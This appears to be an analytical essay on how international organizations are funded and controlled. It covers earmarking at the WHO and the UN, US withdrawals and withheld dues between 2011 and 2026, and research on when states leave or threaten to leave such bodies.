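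The WHO's assembly approves a programme budget for all the organization's regular work, but donors restrict how most of the money can be used. According to a document for the 2025 assembly, the WHO had $210 million less than the approved budget. The shortfall was $581 million when it compared the money it could actually use with the salaries and activities it had to pay for. The WHO attributed the difference mainly to conditions on most of the available funds. Some programmes had more money than they needed, and the WHO could not move the surplus to the others.

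Members began to address the problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2021 they set up a working group under Björn Kümmel of Germany, and in May 2022 the assembly adopted the group's recommendations. Members would gradually raise their dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest, compared with 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21, according to WHO (2022). The core budget excludes emergency appeals and polio work, so dues would still provide less than half of WHO's total funding.

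In the ten-donor example, raising dues from $100 million to $250 million and cutting earmarked money to $250 million would increase the sum the assembly can allocate from $20 million to $177.5 million. That sum would grow almost ninefold because the fixed costs stay the same.

In May 2025, as the United States was withdrawing, the World Health Assembly raised dues by 20%. The increase adds about $180 million over two years, as Chakamba (2025) reports in *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*. The assembly also cut the planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, so dues will cover a larger share partly because the budget is smaller.

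Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* describes tense debates over the rise in dues, in which sceptical governments demanded more efficiency and clearer accounts of spending. Those governments were bargaining over the whole budget in front of the other members, whereas a government negotiating an earmarked grant bargains only with the secretariat and only over its own project.

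### What tighter control costs

Heinzel and colleagues studied whether organizations manage earmarked projects as well as projects funded from core money. They collected data on 7,571 projects that five development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020, and counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked. Their main test covered the World Bank, whose independent evaluators rate the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. They controlled for country, sector and year of approval.

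The Bank's rating was about 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects, a small difference equivalent to evaluators marking six in every hundred projects one step lower. The cost difference was much larger. Among up to 3,093 projects with data on staff supervision, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable ones.

Donors may earmark money for pet projects, which might go badly whoever paid for them. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues used donors' preference for some types of loan over others. Trust funds contribute to about 80% of traditional investment loans but only 35% of loans that support a government's policy reforms. The researchers used the earmarked share of each loan type in each year to predict which projects would be earmarked for reasons unrelated to the project. The results pointed in the same direction as their simpler estimates but differed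 in size, and the researchers concede that some readers may doubt the method.

Among the other four lenders, only the African Development Bank also showed a statistically significant drop in ratings. The Asian Development Bank's estimate was negative but uncertain, the Caribbean Development Bank supplied only 14 projects, and the estimate for the International Fund for Agricultural Development was slightly positive. More importantly, the effect did not hold when the study measured whether projects achieved their aims. The study therefore supports the claim that earmarked projects are more expensive to run and slightly less well managed, but not that they fail more often.

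The paperwork seems to be a large part of the reason the Bank's ratings fell on trust-funded projects. When donors financed a project alongside the Bank instead of through a trust fund, the ratings did not fall, although supervision still cost more. Among trust-funded projects, ratings fell most in budget-support loans, which leave the Bank little room to assign more staff. In investment projects, the Bank spent more on supervision and quality fell less.

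The extra spending did not produce better ratings than core-funded projects received, even if donors were paying for close supervision.

### Discipline or drift?

The principal-agent argument for earmarking is that a donor that specifies the work and demands reports leaves staff less room to pursue their own aims. A donor that wanted evidence for each project would probably have noticed the poorly documented payments that M'Bow approved at UNESCO. Heinzel and colleagues also report that the donors most concerned with performance tend to be more interested in earmarking.

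Each donor checks its own projects, but nobody gains much from checking whether the projects add up to a sensible programme. Reporting to donors and raising the next grant also take staff time away from work in the field.

The opposing argument is that earmarking causes its own drift, toward whatever donors will pay for. This differs from secretariat drift and majority drift because it can happen even when the staff do exactly what they promised and the majority voted for something else. The assembly can tell the director-general to refuse money that doesn't fit the approved plan, but it would then have to raise dues or accept a smaller organization.

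In health, Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods made a similar argument in *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013). They compared the WHO and the World Bank with two newer bodies, the Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) and Gavi (vaccines). The newer bodies have narrower aims and depend on money that donors can withhold at any time. In their view, this lets governments pursue their own priorities through arrangements that look collective. The argument is based on how the institutions are designed, so it explains their appeal to donors better than it measures what donors gained from them.

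Work published since 2025 is mostly descriptive. In *Cut to the Quick*, Hendra (2026) blames donors for part of the inefficiency they complain about, because years of funding separate projects fragmented the UN's development work. Hendra was a UN official for 32 years and has reason to defend the institution. He cites a study by Cepei and the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, which found that a few large donors hold financial control, only 12% of funding is voluntary core money overseen by the boards, and the countries receiving aid have little say globally.

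Of the two accounts, drift has somewhat better evidence. The WHO's shortfall shows directly that donors' money did not match the plan that members had approved, but not that staff changed their proposals to attract grants, which is the more serious charge. Testing that charge would require comparing what staff planned before and after a large donor announced its interests, and none of these studies does so.

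A grant agreement makes staff spend one donor's money as that donor wants, but nobody has shown that it makes them follow the wishes of the members as a whole. The costs Heinzel and colleagues found also count against the claim that earmarking makes the organization more efficient.

The case against earmarking has a weakness too, because core money did not fall in dollar terms while earmarked money doubled. For the UN as a whole, the earmarked money was therefore mainly an addition, and a somewhat more expensive vaccination project is still better than none. The case is stronger if donors would otherwise have raised their core contributions, but no one can observe what they would have done.

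### Why donors keep earmarking

In 2019 UN members and agencies launched the Funding Compact, in which governments promised to give a larger share of their money as core funding and the agencies promised more transparency and efficiency. Graham reported in 2024 that the core share of voluntary funding had fallen since then. Sweden and Belgium limit earmarking in their own aid, but surveys find that voters in donor countries prefer it because they worry about how organizations spend their money.

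Graham thinks a shift back toward core funding would probably leave the UN with less money overall, because donors use earmarked gifts in place of aid they would otherwise run themselves. The 2025 cuts did not restore the balance between core and earmarked funding. According to Hendra, core contributions to the UN fell by 27% that year, the largest annual drop on record.

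## Funding cut-offs and withdrawals, 2011–2026

A donor that earmarks its money keeps paying, but between 2011 and 2026 the United States more often stopped paying an organization, gave notice that it would leave, or did both. At the Universal Postal Union it wanted one rule changed, and got the change within a year. At UNESCO, laws Congress had passed in the 1990s cut off funding automatically. In several of the latest cases it is hard to say what the other members could have done to keep the United States in.

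### UNESCO and the automatic penalty

On 31 October 2011 UNESCO's General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. US laws passed in 1990 and 1994 barred the government from funding any UN agency that gave the PLO the same standing as member states, or that granted full membership to a group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood. Neither law let the president make an exception. The United States cancelled a $60 million payment due that November and paid no more dues for the rest of its membership.

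The laws made the threatened cut-off almost certain, raising *p* in the formula for exit threats almost to one. Delegates knew before they voted that admitting Palestine would cost UNESCO 22% of its dues, about $72 million a year. But each government would bear only a small share of the loss, and many cared a great deal about recognizing Palestine.

After the vote, the laws prevented the president from offering to resume payments in return for concessions such as fewer resolutions against Israel. Funding could resume only if Palestine stopped being a member, and UNESCO's constitution provides for expulsion only when the UN has expelled the state first. Palestine was not a UN member, so UNESCO had no procedure for reversing the decision even if the majority had wanted to. The Obama administration asked Congress for the power to waive the laws, and Congress refused.

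The laws may have worked better as a warning to other agencies. Palestinian officials had talked of applying to more agencies, but in the following years Palestine did not become a full member of the WHO or the ILO. The prospect of losing American money gave both agencies a reason to avoid the question of Palestinian membership.

UNESCO also suspends the vote of a member that falls about two years behind on its dues, and the United States lost its vote in the General Conference in November 2013. For 2014–15 the conference approved a nominal budget of $653 million but a spending plan of $507 million, 22% less. Irina Bokova, the director-general, cut posts and raised an emergency fund from other governments.

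In October 2017 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO, citing unpaid American dues, the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. The withdrawal at the end of 2018 cost UNESCO no additional money, since Washington had paid no dues for seven years. Its main practical effect was to stop the American debt from growing beyond about $619 million.

Congress allowed a waiver in December 2022, partly to counter Chinese influence at UNESCO. The Biden administration offered to repay the debt in instalments, and in June 2023 the members accepted by 132 votes to 10. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the return to better management and finances at UNESCO and to US reluctance to let China set global standards. Palestine was still a member, so the United States returned without the change its laws had demanded.

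By then UNESCO depended much less on Washington. UNESCO said in 2025 that the American share of its total budget had fallen to 8%. The United States still owed 22% of the dues, which implies that dues supplied only about 36% of UNESCO's money. The rest was mostly voluntary contributions, which Audrey Azoulay, Bokova's successor, said had doubled since 2018. UNESCO protected itself against the loss of one large payer by relying more on many smaller donors, who usually earmark their gifts.

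The United States announced its third withdrawal from UNESCO on 22 July 2025, effective 31 December 2026. According to TRT World, the State Department objected to Palestine's membership, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". UN members had adopted those goals in 2015 with American support. In its notice, the United States made no demand that UNESCO's director-general could have met in the seventeen months before the withdrawal takes effect.

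### The Postal Union, 2018–2019

The Universal Postal Union sets the fees that national postal services pay one another to deliver international mail. When a small packet travels from Shenzhen to Chicago, China's postal service keeps the postage and pays the US Postal Service a fee for the final delivery. The union's rules fixed these fees for packets of up to two kilograms and charged poorer countries less, and China had long paid one of the lower rates. As online shopping grew, the US Postal Service came to lose well over $100 million a year on incoming packets. A seller in China could sometimes ship to an American customer for less than a seller in the next state could.

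In August 2018 President Trump ordered officials to seek a change to the Universal Postal Union's delivery fees. A congress of the union in Addis Ababa the next month did not settle the matter, and on 17 October the State Department gave formal notice that the United States would withdraw in a year. It said that the United States would start setting its own delivery fees, but that it was ready to rescind the notice if the union agreed to let it set them while remaining a member.

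The members called a special congress, which opened in Geneva on 24 September 2019, about three weeks before the deadline. Delegates first voted down the proposal Washington favoured, which would have let every country set its own rates at once. The next day they adopted a compromise without opposition. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of such mail a year, a threshold chosen with the United States in mind, could set their own rates from July 2020, up to 70% of their domestic charge for a comparable service. Other countries would get the same right in stages between 2021 and 2025. The United States promised the union about $40 million over five years and withdrew its notice in mid-October.

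The complaint concerned a single set of rates, and anyone could check whether the union had changed it. Several other countries that received more packets than they sent had the same grievance. But the threat probably worked mainly because refusing the demand would not have saved the low rates, since the United States could charge whatever it liked once outside the union. In the formula, *V*, the value of keeping the disputed policy, was therefore close to zero for the countries that benefited from it once they believed the notice. Refusing would also have lost them a common system for exchanging mail with the world's largest importer.

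Leaving the Universal Postal Union would have hurt the United States as well. The Postal Service would have needed separate agreements with other countries' postal services, and state officials worried about ballots from Americans voting abroad. Both sides therefore had a reason to settle and a deadline for doing so.

### Leaving the WHO

The United States has twice given notice that it would leave the WHO. In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump wrote to its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, demanding major improvements within thirty days and proof of independence from China. He did not name any rule for the WHO to change. Trump announced the withdrawal eleven days later, before the deadline, and gave formal notice in July. The WHO's assembly had meanwhile agreed to an independent review of the pandemic response, but the European Union had proposed it and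 many governments wanted one anyway. President Biden cancelled the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, so the United States stayed mainly because of an election rather than any reform.

Trump restarted the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as a one-year withdrawal. In his order, Trump objected to the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, political influence from member states, and American dues he considered too high compared with China's. He set no conditions for staying. He also ordered American negotiators to leave the talks on a pandemic agreement, and officials to look for other partners to take over the WHO's work.

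The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the UN received the notice. A later Congressional Research Service briefing gives the date as 1 January, which would be less than a year after the notice. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current fiscal year. The United States left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

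The United States provided 20% of the WHO's budget in 2022 and 2023, according to Kauffmann's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* (2026). That is roughly $670 million a year, based on the WHO's 2023 income of $3.34 billion. In May 2025 the other members approved a rise in dues that brings in about $90 million a year, or about a seventh of the lost American funding. The ILO's members replaced about the same fraction of its lost funding in 1978. China also promised the WHO $500 million over five years, though it is unclear how much of that is new money.

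The WHO covered the rest by shrinking. It halved its senior management team, reduced its departments from 76 to 34 and planned to lose more than 2,000 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by the middle of 2026. Some of these cuts resemble what American critics of the bureaucracy had asked for, but the WHO made them because it had lost funding, and they didn't bring the United States back.

The members also completed the pandemic agreement without the United States. They had negotiated for three years, with American participation until January 2025, and the assembly adopted the text that May. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an agreement so broad and binding might not have been possible if the United States had stayed in the talks. That may be right, because American negotiators had resisted some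 of the provisions on sharing technology, but most of the text was already in place when they left. The members also put off the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt it. So the case is weak evidence that a dissatisfied member's exit frees the others to cooperate.

### The list of 66

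In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every international organization the United States belonged to. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was to report which ones were contrary to American interests and whether they could be reformed. On 7 January 2026 Trump issued a memorandum telling agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 bodies.

Of the 66 organizations and treaties from which Trump withdrew the US, 31 are part of the UN. They include the 1992 climate convention, the UN's trade and development conference, UN Women, the UN Democracy Fund and the economic commissions for four regions. The other 35 include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and groups working on renewable energy, piracy and counterterrorism. The White House said that these bodies advanced "globalist agendas over U.S. priorities" or dealt with important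 issues inefficiently, according to Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*.

The list is less sweeping than its length suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some other entries, including the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to withdraw from. Kauffmann estimates that all the organizations the United States announced it was leaving between January 2025 and January 2026 received only 4% of what it gave international organizations in 2023.

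The United States has stayed in the organizations where it has the most power or the most trade at stake. These include the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, the World Bank and the IMF, where the Treasury has pressed its own demands, and the World Trade Organization and the International Maritime Organization. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations* reports that the administration told Congress it meant to keep funding the agencies for nuclear energy, civil aviation, telecommunications and chemical weapons.

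How much of the memorandum the government has carried out depends on the type of body. For most of the UN bodies listed, leaving means that the United States stops attending and stops making voluntary contributions. Its dues don't fall, because the UN funds many of these offices from its regular budget and bills each member for a share of the whole. The day after the memorandum, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the United States had a "legal obligation" to keep paying (Amiri, 2026, *UN chief says the U.S. has 'legal obligation' to fund agencies*).

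Treaties take longer to leave. The climate convention requires a year's notice, so the United States cannot leave before 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty the Senate approved. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the government as "in the process of" leaving the UN bodies.

The United States also left the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law, in January 2026. On 28 September it gave notice that it would leave GRECO, a European group that monitors how well governments prevent corruption. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

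The bodies on the list have mostly carried on with less money. Kauffmann expected the climate convention and the IPCC to lose around 22% of their budgets. In December 2026 governments agreed on an IPCC budget for 2027 after three days of online talks, ending fears that the panel would have to suspend its work. UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* reports that they put off funding some meetings, though this was because they disagreed about when the next major reports should appear.

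### Unpaid dues at the UN

The money Washington did not pay has mattered much more than the list. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", and in February the United States paid $160 million. The table shows what it still owed, using figures from Reuters' *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service.

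| 2026 | Owed to the regular budget | Owed for peacekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Start of February | $2.19 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 30 April | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 30 September | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion |

In August the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo (ABC News, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). The regular-budget debt fell by about $727 million between April and September, so the United States had presumably paid the $725 million. But new peacekeeping bills came due over the same months, and the total debt fell only from $4.28 billion to $4.26 billion.

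That total is close to two years of American dues, the point at which the Charter takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly. Dues for the last two years come to roughly $4.5 billion, calculated by applying the American shares to the UN's budgets. The United States was in much the same position in 1999, when the Helms-Biden law helped it keep its vote.

Other members pay late too. In the spring of 2026 China owed the regular budget $429 million and Japan $152 million, according to the United Nations.

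An old accounting rule had made matters worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money against members' next dues. If one member refused to pay its 22% of a $100 million budget, the UN could spend only $78 million, and the missing $22 million would count as unspent. The UN would then credit that $22 million to all members, including the one that had not paid. If the same member refused again the next year, the UN would collect only about $61 million.

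On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN now returns unspent money only if it actually received it. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that under the old rule the UN would have had to give back $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, about 13% of the 2026 total. The change does not replace the missing dues, but a member that withholds money no longer causes a second loss the following year, so withholding now puts less pressure on the UN.

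### UN80 and the shrinking budget

Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025. Under it, the UN is looking for savings in the secretariat, reviewing nearly 4,000 mandates from its members, and considering mergers between agencies, such as UN Women and the UN Population Fund.

The Secretary-General proposed cutting the regular budget for 2026 by 15% and posts by almost 19%. On 30 December 2025 the Assembly approved $3.45 billion by consensus, about 7% less than in 2025 but roughly $200 million more than he had requested, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). Some accounts mistakenly give the proposed 15% as the final cut. The UN abolished 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, and the total had reached 3,116 by October. In July the Assembly also cut the peacekeeping budget by 10% from the year before, to $5.1 billion,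 according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an opinion article.

The proposal for 2027 is smaller again, at $3.3 billion. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) puts the cut at $40.8 million, or 1.2%. The published totals differ by more than that, probably because they cover different items. Guterres wants to move more posts to Nairobi and other cheaper cities and to downgrade 14 senior positions. For the first time, the proposal includes expected cost changes from the start, so the secretariat will not issue a revised forecast later in the year.

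### Did American pressure produce the cuts?

In April 2026 the United States circulated two diplomatic notes listing nine "quick-hit" reforms it wanted before it would release more money to the UN. These included changes to the pension system, fewer senior posts, an end to business-class travel for many staff on long flights, and a 10% cut in long-standing peacekeeping missions. Another reform would stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a fund that the secretary-general can spend at his discretion. A UN spokesman answered that the dues were a treaty obligation.

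The notes cannot have caused most of the cuts, because Guterres had started UN80 a year earlier and the Assembly had already adopted the 2026 budget. The unpaid dues are a much better explanation, since a secretariat that cannot meet its payroll has to cut even without instructions. The UN says it did not design UN80 to solve the cash shortage, but the shortage clearly made members more willing to accept UN80.

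The notes may have sped up later steps, such as the proposal to downgrade senior posts. Dunyo IA's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026) reports that the State Department tied the planned $725 million payment toward its UN debt to further reforms and spending cuts. The effect is harder to judge because the department did not measure it. Its inspector general found in January 2026 that the responsible bureau "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for UN reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

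Washington also saved less than it suggested. According to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*, Trump told the Assembly in September that he had saved over $1 billion by cutting UN bureaucracy. The regular budget fell by about $270 million, and the American share of that is $59 million. Peacekeeping cuts would add perhaps $150 million. The $1 billion may include other members' savings, or money the United States owed and did not pay.

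The threat to cut funding failed when the majority cared about a decision. In July 2026 the United States warned that it would reassess its funding and engagement if the General Assembly extended the term of Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. The Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give him four more years (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). The United States was already withholding billions, so the new threat added little to what members expected to lose.

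The shrinking budget has also helped governments that want less scrutiny. More than forty countries complained in December 2025 that the cuts fell disproportionately on human rights work. In November 2026 the committee that reviews the budget recommended removing 7 of the 17 posts planned for a new body that will collect evidence of crimes in Afghanistan, including the Taliban's persecution of women. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Committee Proposes Drastic Cuts to Afghanistan Investigations* (2026), asks the Assembly to reject the recommendation. Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations*, reports that China has used the budget negotiations to press for such cuts, with less American resistance than before. In June 2026, however, European and Latin American governments saved a human rights post in Haiti that China wanted to abolish.

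### Reform or departure?

Cottiero argues that earlier American exits were tactical, meant to force reforms, while the present retreat rests on hostility to international organizations in general. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the official who planned the 1984 exit from UNESCO also expected to leave, but it fits most of what happened after 2017. A useful way to tell the two kinds of exit apart is to check whether Washington named a change that the organization could make and said what it would do in return.

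| Action | What Washington asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO dues stopped, 2011 | No Palestinian membership | Palestine stayed; UNESCO found other money |
| UNESCO exit, 2018 | Reform and less bias against Israel, without details | Some improvement; return in 2023 |
| Postal Union notice, 2018 | The right to set its own delivery rates | Granted within a year |
| WHO notice, 2020 | Unspecified improvements; independence from China | New president cancelled the notice |
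| WHO exit, 2026 | Nothing specific | Smaller WHO; agreement without Washington |
| UNESCO notice, 2025 | Nothing specific | Exit due on 31 December 2026 |
| List of 66 bodies, 2026 | Nothing specific | Partly carried out |
| UN dues withheld, 2025–26 | Nine reforms, named in April 2026 | Large cuts, mostly begun earlier |

The review behind the 66 withdrawals was supposed to consider whether each organization could be reformed, but the government had not published the review when the list came out. Organizations that wanted to satisfy the administration therefore could not find out how. For many of them, knowing would not have helped, because the administration objected to the subject they worked on, and a body like UN Women could not stop working on women's rights and still have a purpose.

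In some cases non-payment served no visible aim. The US administration had listed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons among the agencies it intended to fund, and it did not object to the organization's work on destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Yet by October 2026 the United States had paid only a fifth of its contribution of about €17 million for the year. In November the organization was missing a quarter of its annual budget and was considering pausing that work, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

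The United States first tried giving notice of withdrawal as a tactic at the ILO, but it has now stopped paying its dues there without giving notice. El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026) reports that Washington last paid in 2023 and owes about €280 million, 70% of all the dues outstanding, but still sits on the Governing Body. The ILO has approved cutting 120 posts, and its staff union expects as many as 600 to go by the end of 2027. By custom, an American holds one of the deputy director-general posts. Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general, said in November 2026 that he had left that post vacant because the United States had not paid, and that he would decide what to do with it within about a month.

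## What studies of all exits and threats show

Most of the best-known attempts to regain control of an international organization were American, and the United States is an unusual member because it usually pays the most and can manage without many of the bodies it leaves. Cases also tend to become famous because something dramatic followed. Studies that include quieter cases give a better idea of what usually happens when a state leaves or threatens to. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) includes the Seychelles, which left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign exchange and the organization expected $550,000 a year from it. The country rejoined once its finances had improved.

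### Counting exits

States do not report their departures to any central register, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports in the Factiva database and added what they found in organizations' archives and other published work. They counted 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals that took place by 2022, and the rest were suspensions, in which the other members shut a state out.

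The count of withdrawals overstates how often states have used exit as a tool of control, because some states left without trying to reform the organization. Withdrawals can also be hard to tell apart from suspensions. African regional organizations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and the three governments then left the Economic Community of West African States to save face. South Africa left the FAO in the 1960s partly because it expected the other members to punish it for apartheid. Four countries left the Central European Free Trade Agreement in 2004 because they were joining the European Union.

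Withdrawals are rare, at three or four a year, and have not become more common recently. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) uses an earlier version of the data, with one observation for each member of each organization in each year. It records 188 withdrawals in more than 160,000 observations, so a member had about a one in 860 chance of leaving a given organization in a given year. Withdrawals have clustered in periods of upheaval. The Axis powers and their allies left several bodies between 1935 and 1940, and Eastern European governments left others between 1949 and 1952.

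### Which states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move, which would explain why states often leave after their preferences have diverged from those of other members. Such a state is less satisfied and less able to win votes. On their account, a state is also more likely to leave when its power is declining, because it expects to have less influence later and so has a reason to press its demands now.

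The evidence on preferences is strong. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, testing a different theory, also found that states were more likely to leave when their UN General Assembly votes differed more from those of an organization's other members. The evidence on declining power is weaker. Their estimate of its effect was in the expected direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect. They measured decline as the change in a state's capabilities from one year to the next, which may miss a decline that takes decades.

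Neither nationalism nor a change of government between left and right helped to predict withdrawals. Most nationalist and populist governments never withdrew from an international organization. These findings are averages since 1945, so nationalism may still explain particular cases.

### How many threats states carry out

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out about 10% of their threats to withdraw, but a study of regional organizations suggests a higher share. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organizations between 1945 and 2022. If every exit had followed one of these threats, states would have carried out about 40% of them. The true share must be lower because some states leave without warning, but it would be as low as 10% only if about 38 of the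 50 exits had come without a threat.

The two studies may define a threat differently, and a loose definition that covers every angry remark by a minister will include many empty threats. The two counts suggest a starting value between 10% and 40% for *p*, the chance that a state will leave if the others refuse its demands. Evidence about the particular state should matter more than either figure.

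In a 2023 article in *Global Perspectives*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined when threats to leave lead to reform. They have since cited it in arguing that some states would lose too much by leaving for their threats to be credible, and that even important states do not always get what they want. They also argue that a state that threatens too often loses credibility.

The International Whaling Commission shows how much the success of a threat to leave depends on what the state demands. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave over changes to the commission's quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats. The Netherlands left, but returned in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the members agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Japan announced its exit in 2018 after many failed attempts to lift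 the ban. Members can raise a quota a little to keep a state in, but a ban leaves much less room for compromise.

### Who returns, and what has changed by then

Many exits are temporary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported in 2024 that 40% of withdrawing states later rejoined, and in 2026 they put the share at about half. It may still rise, because states that left recently have had little time to return.

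A state's return does not show that the organization reformed. South Africa rejoined the FAO in 1993 and the International Organization for Migration in 1997 because it had ended apartheid. The 2024 article sorts exits by economically powerful states by whether the state returned and whether the organization reformed.

| | State returned (53 cases) | State stayed out (55 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Organization reformed | United States and UNESCO, 1983–2003 | United States and the UN's industrial development agency, from 1995 |
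| No reform | South Africa and the FAO, 1960s–1993 | Australia and the International Bauxite Association, from 1991 |

In the article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count the returns but only give examples of reform, so their claim that exit alone rarely triggers deep change rests on their reading of individual cases.

Case studies at the Freie Universität Berlin looked at how regional organizations responded when members left or threatened to leave. Those that changed often became stronger. How much they changed depended on the pressure the threat created, how power and preferences were divided among the members, and outside events that made reform easier. This outcome may not satisfy a state that had complained that an organization had too much power.

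### What leaving costs the state that leaves

Joining an international organization is a promise to behave predictably. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue that leaving makes others doubt a state's remaining promises. This would explain why they found that states that left had lower political risk ratings, fewer new treaties and a poorer chance of winning a Security Council seat. The damage to a state's reputation depended on how good its own reputation and the organization's had been before it left.

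They found that leaving an economic organization did little material harm on average. They had expected this, because states tend to leave when they have little to lose, can often find a substitute and sometimes gain from being outside. The result therefore applies to the states that chose to leave. A state that depended heavily on an organization might lose much more, but such states seldom leave.

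### When one exit leads to others

Most exits do not set off further ones, but the exit of a powerful member can. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that when the largest economy in an organization had left the year before, each remaining member was roughly twenty times as likely to leave, though the data are consistent with anything from seven to sixty times.

The best example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. Britain withdrew in 2012, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list eight governments that followed. Lithuania left within the year and New Zealand a year later. France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark and Greece left between 2014 and 2016, and Slovakia left in 2017.

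Britain's exit from UNIDO may not have caused the other eight, since an earlier departure had a different effect. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave UNIDO, saying that it was ineffective and duplicated other agencies' work. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reorganized. Britain and Germany then decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money. UNIDO's head tried to bring the Americans back but failed.

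The governments that left after 2012 may have reached the same low opinion of UNIDO separately, since the chain took five years and each had time to make its own assessment. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that exits can cluster because several states share a grievance, as at the whaling commission. The statistical estimate doesn't show whether one exit prompts another, because a shared grievance would also make members leave soon after the largest economy. It also doesn't cover the UNIDO chain, since Britain was not UNIDO's largest economy.

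If members expect one exit to lead to others, a powerful state's threat to leave has more force than its own dues suggest, because the expected loss includes the dues of the states likely to follow it.

### Whether the organization survives

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also asked whether withdrawals kill organizations. They studied 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and checked the results with data up to 2020. They counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting of its members for ten years or closed its secretariat. They did not count organizations that merged or had a successor as dead, which left 136 deaths. Their statistical model estimated how much a withdrawal in one year changed the risk of death in the next, allowing for the organization's size, region, purpose and the two world wars.

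One study concludes that withdrawals on average do not raise an international organization's risk of death. It estimates the risk after a withdrawal at about 1.6 times the normal level, but because so few organizations died, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to six times. That range is too wide to show whether ordinary withdrawals are dangerous or safe. The raw counts do support the study's conclusion. Only about 13% of withdrawals were from organizations that later died, and only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal.

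An organization's risk of ending was about five times as high after a founding member left, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20 times. This may be partly because founders leave organizations that are already failing. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new treaty in 1982. The council existed to support the price of tin, and new technology and extra supply from non-members were already making that impossible. It ended in 1990.

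Exits by economically powerful members were associated with an organization's survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas defined powerful members as those among an organization's three largest economies or in its top fifth. Of the 51 organizations that lost such a member, five ceased to exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's exit can push the remaining members to reform the organization or cooperate more closely.

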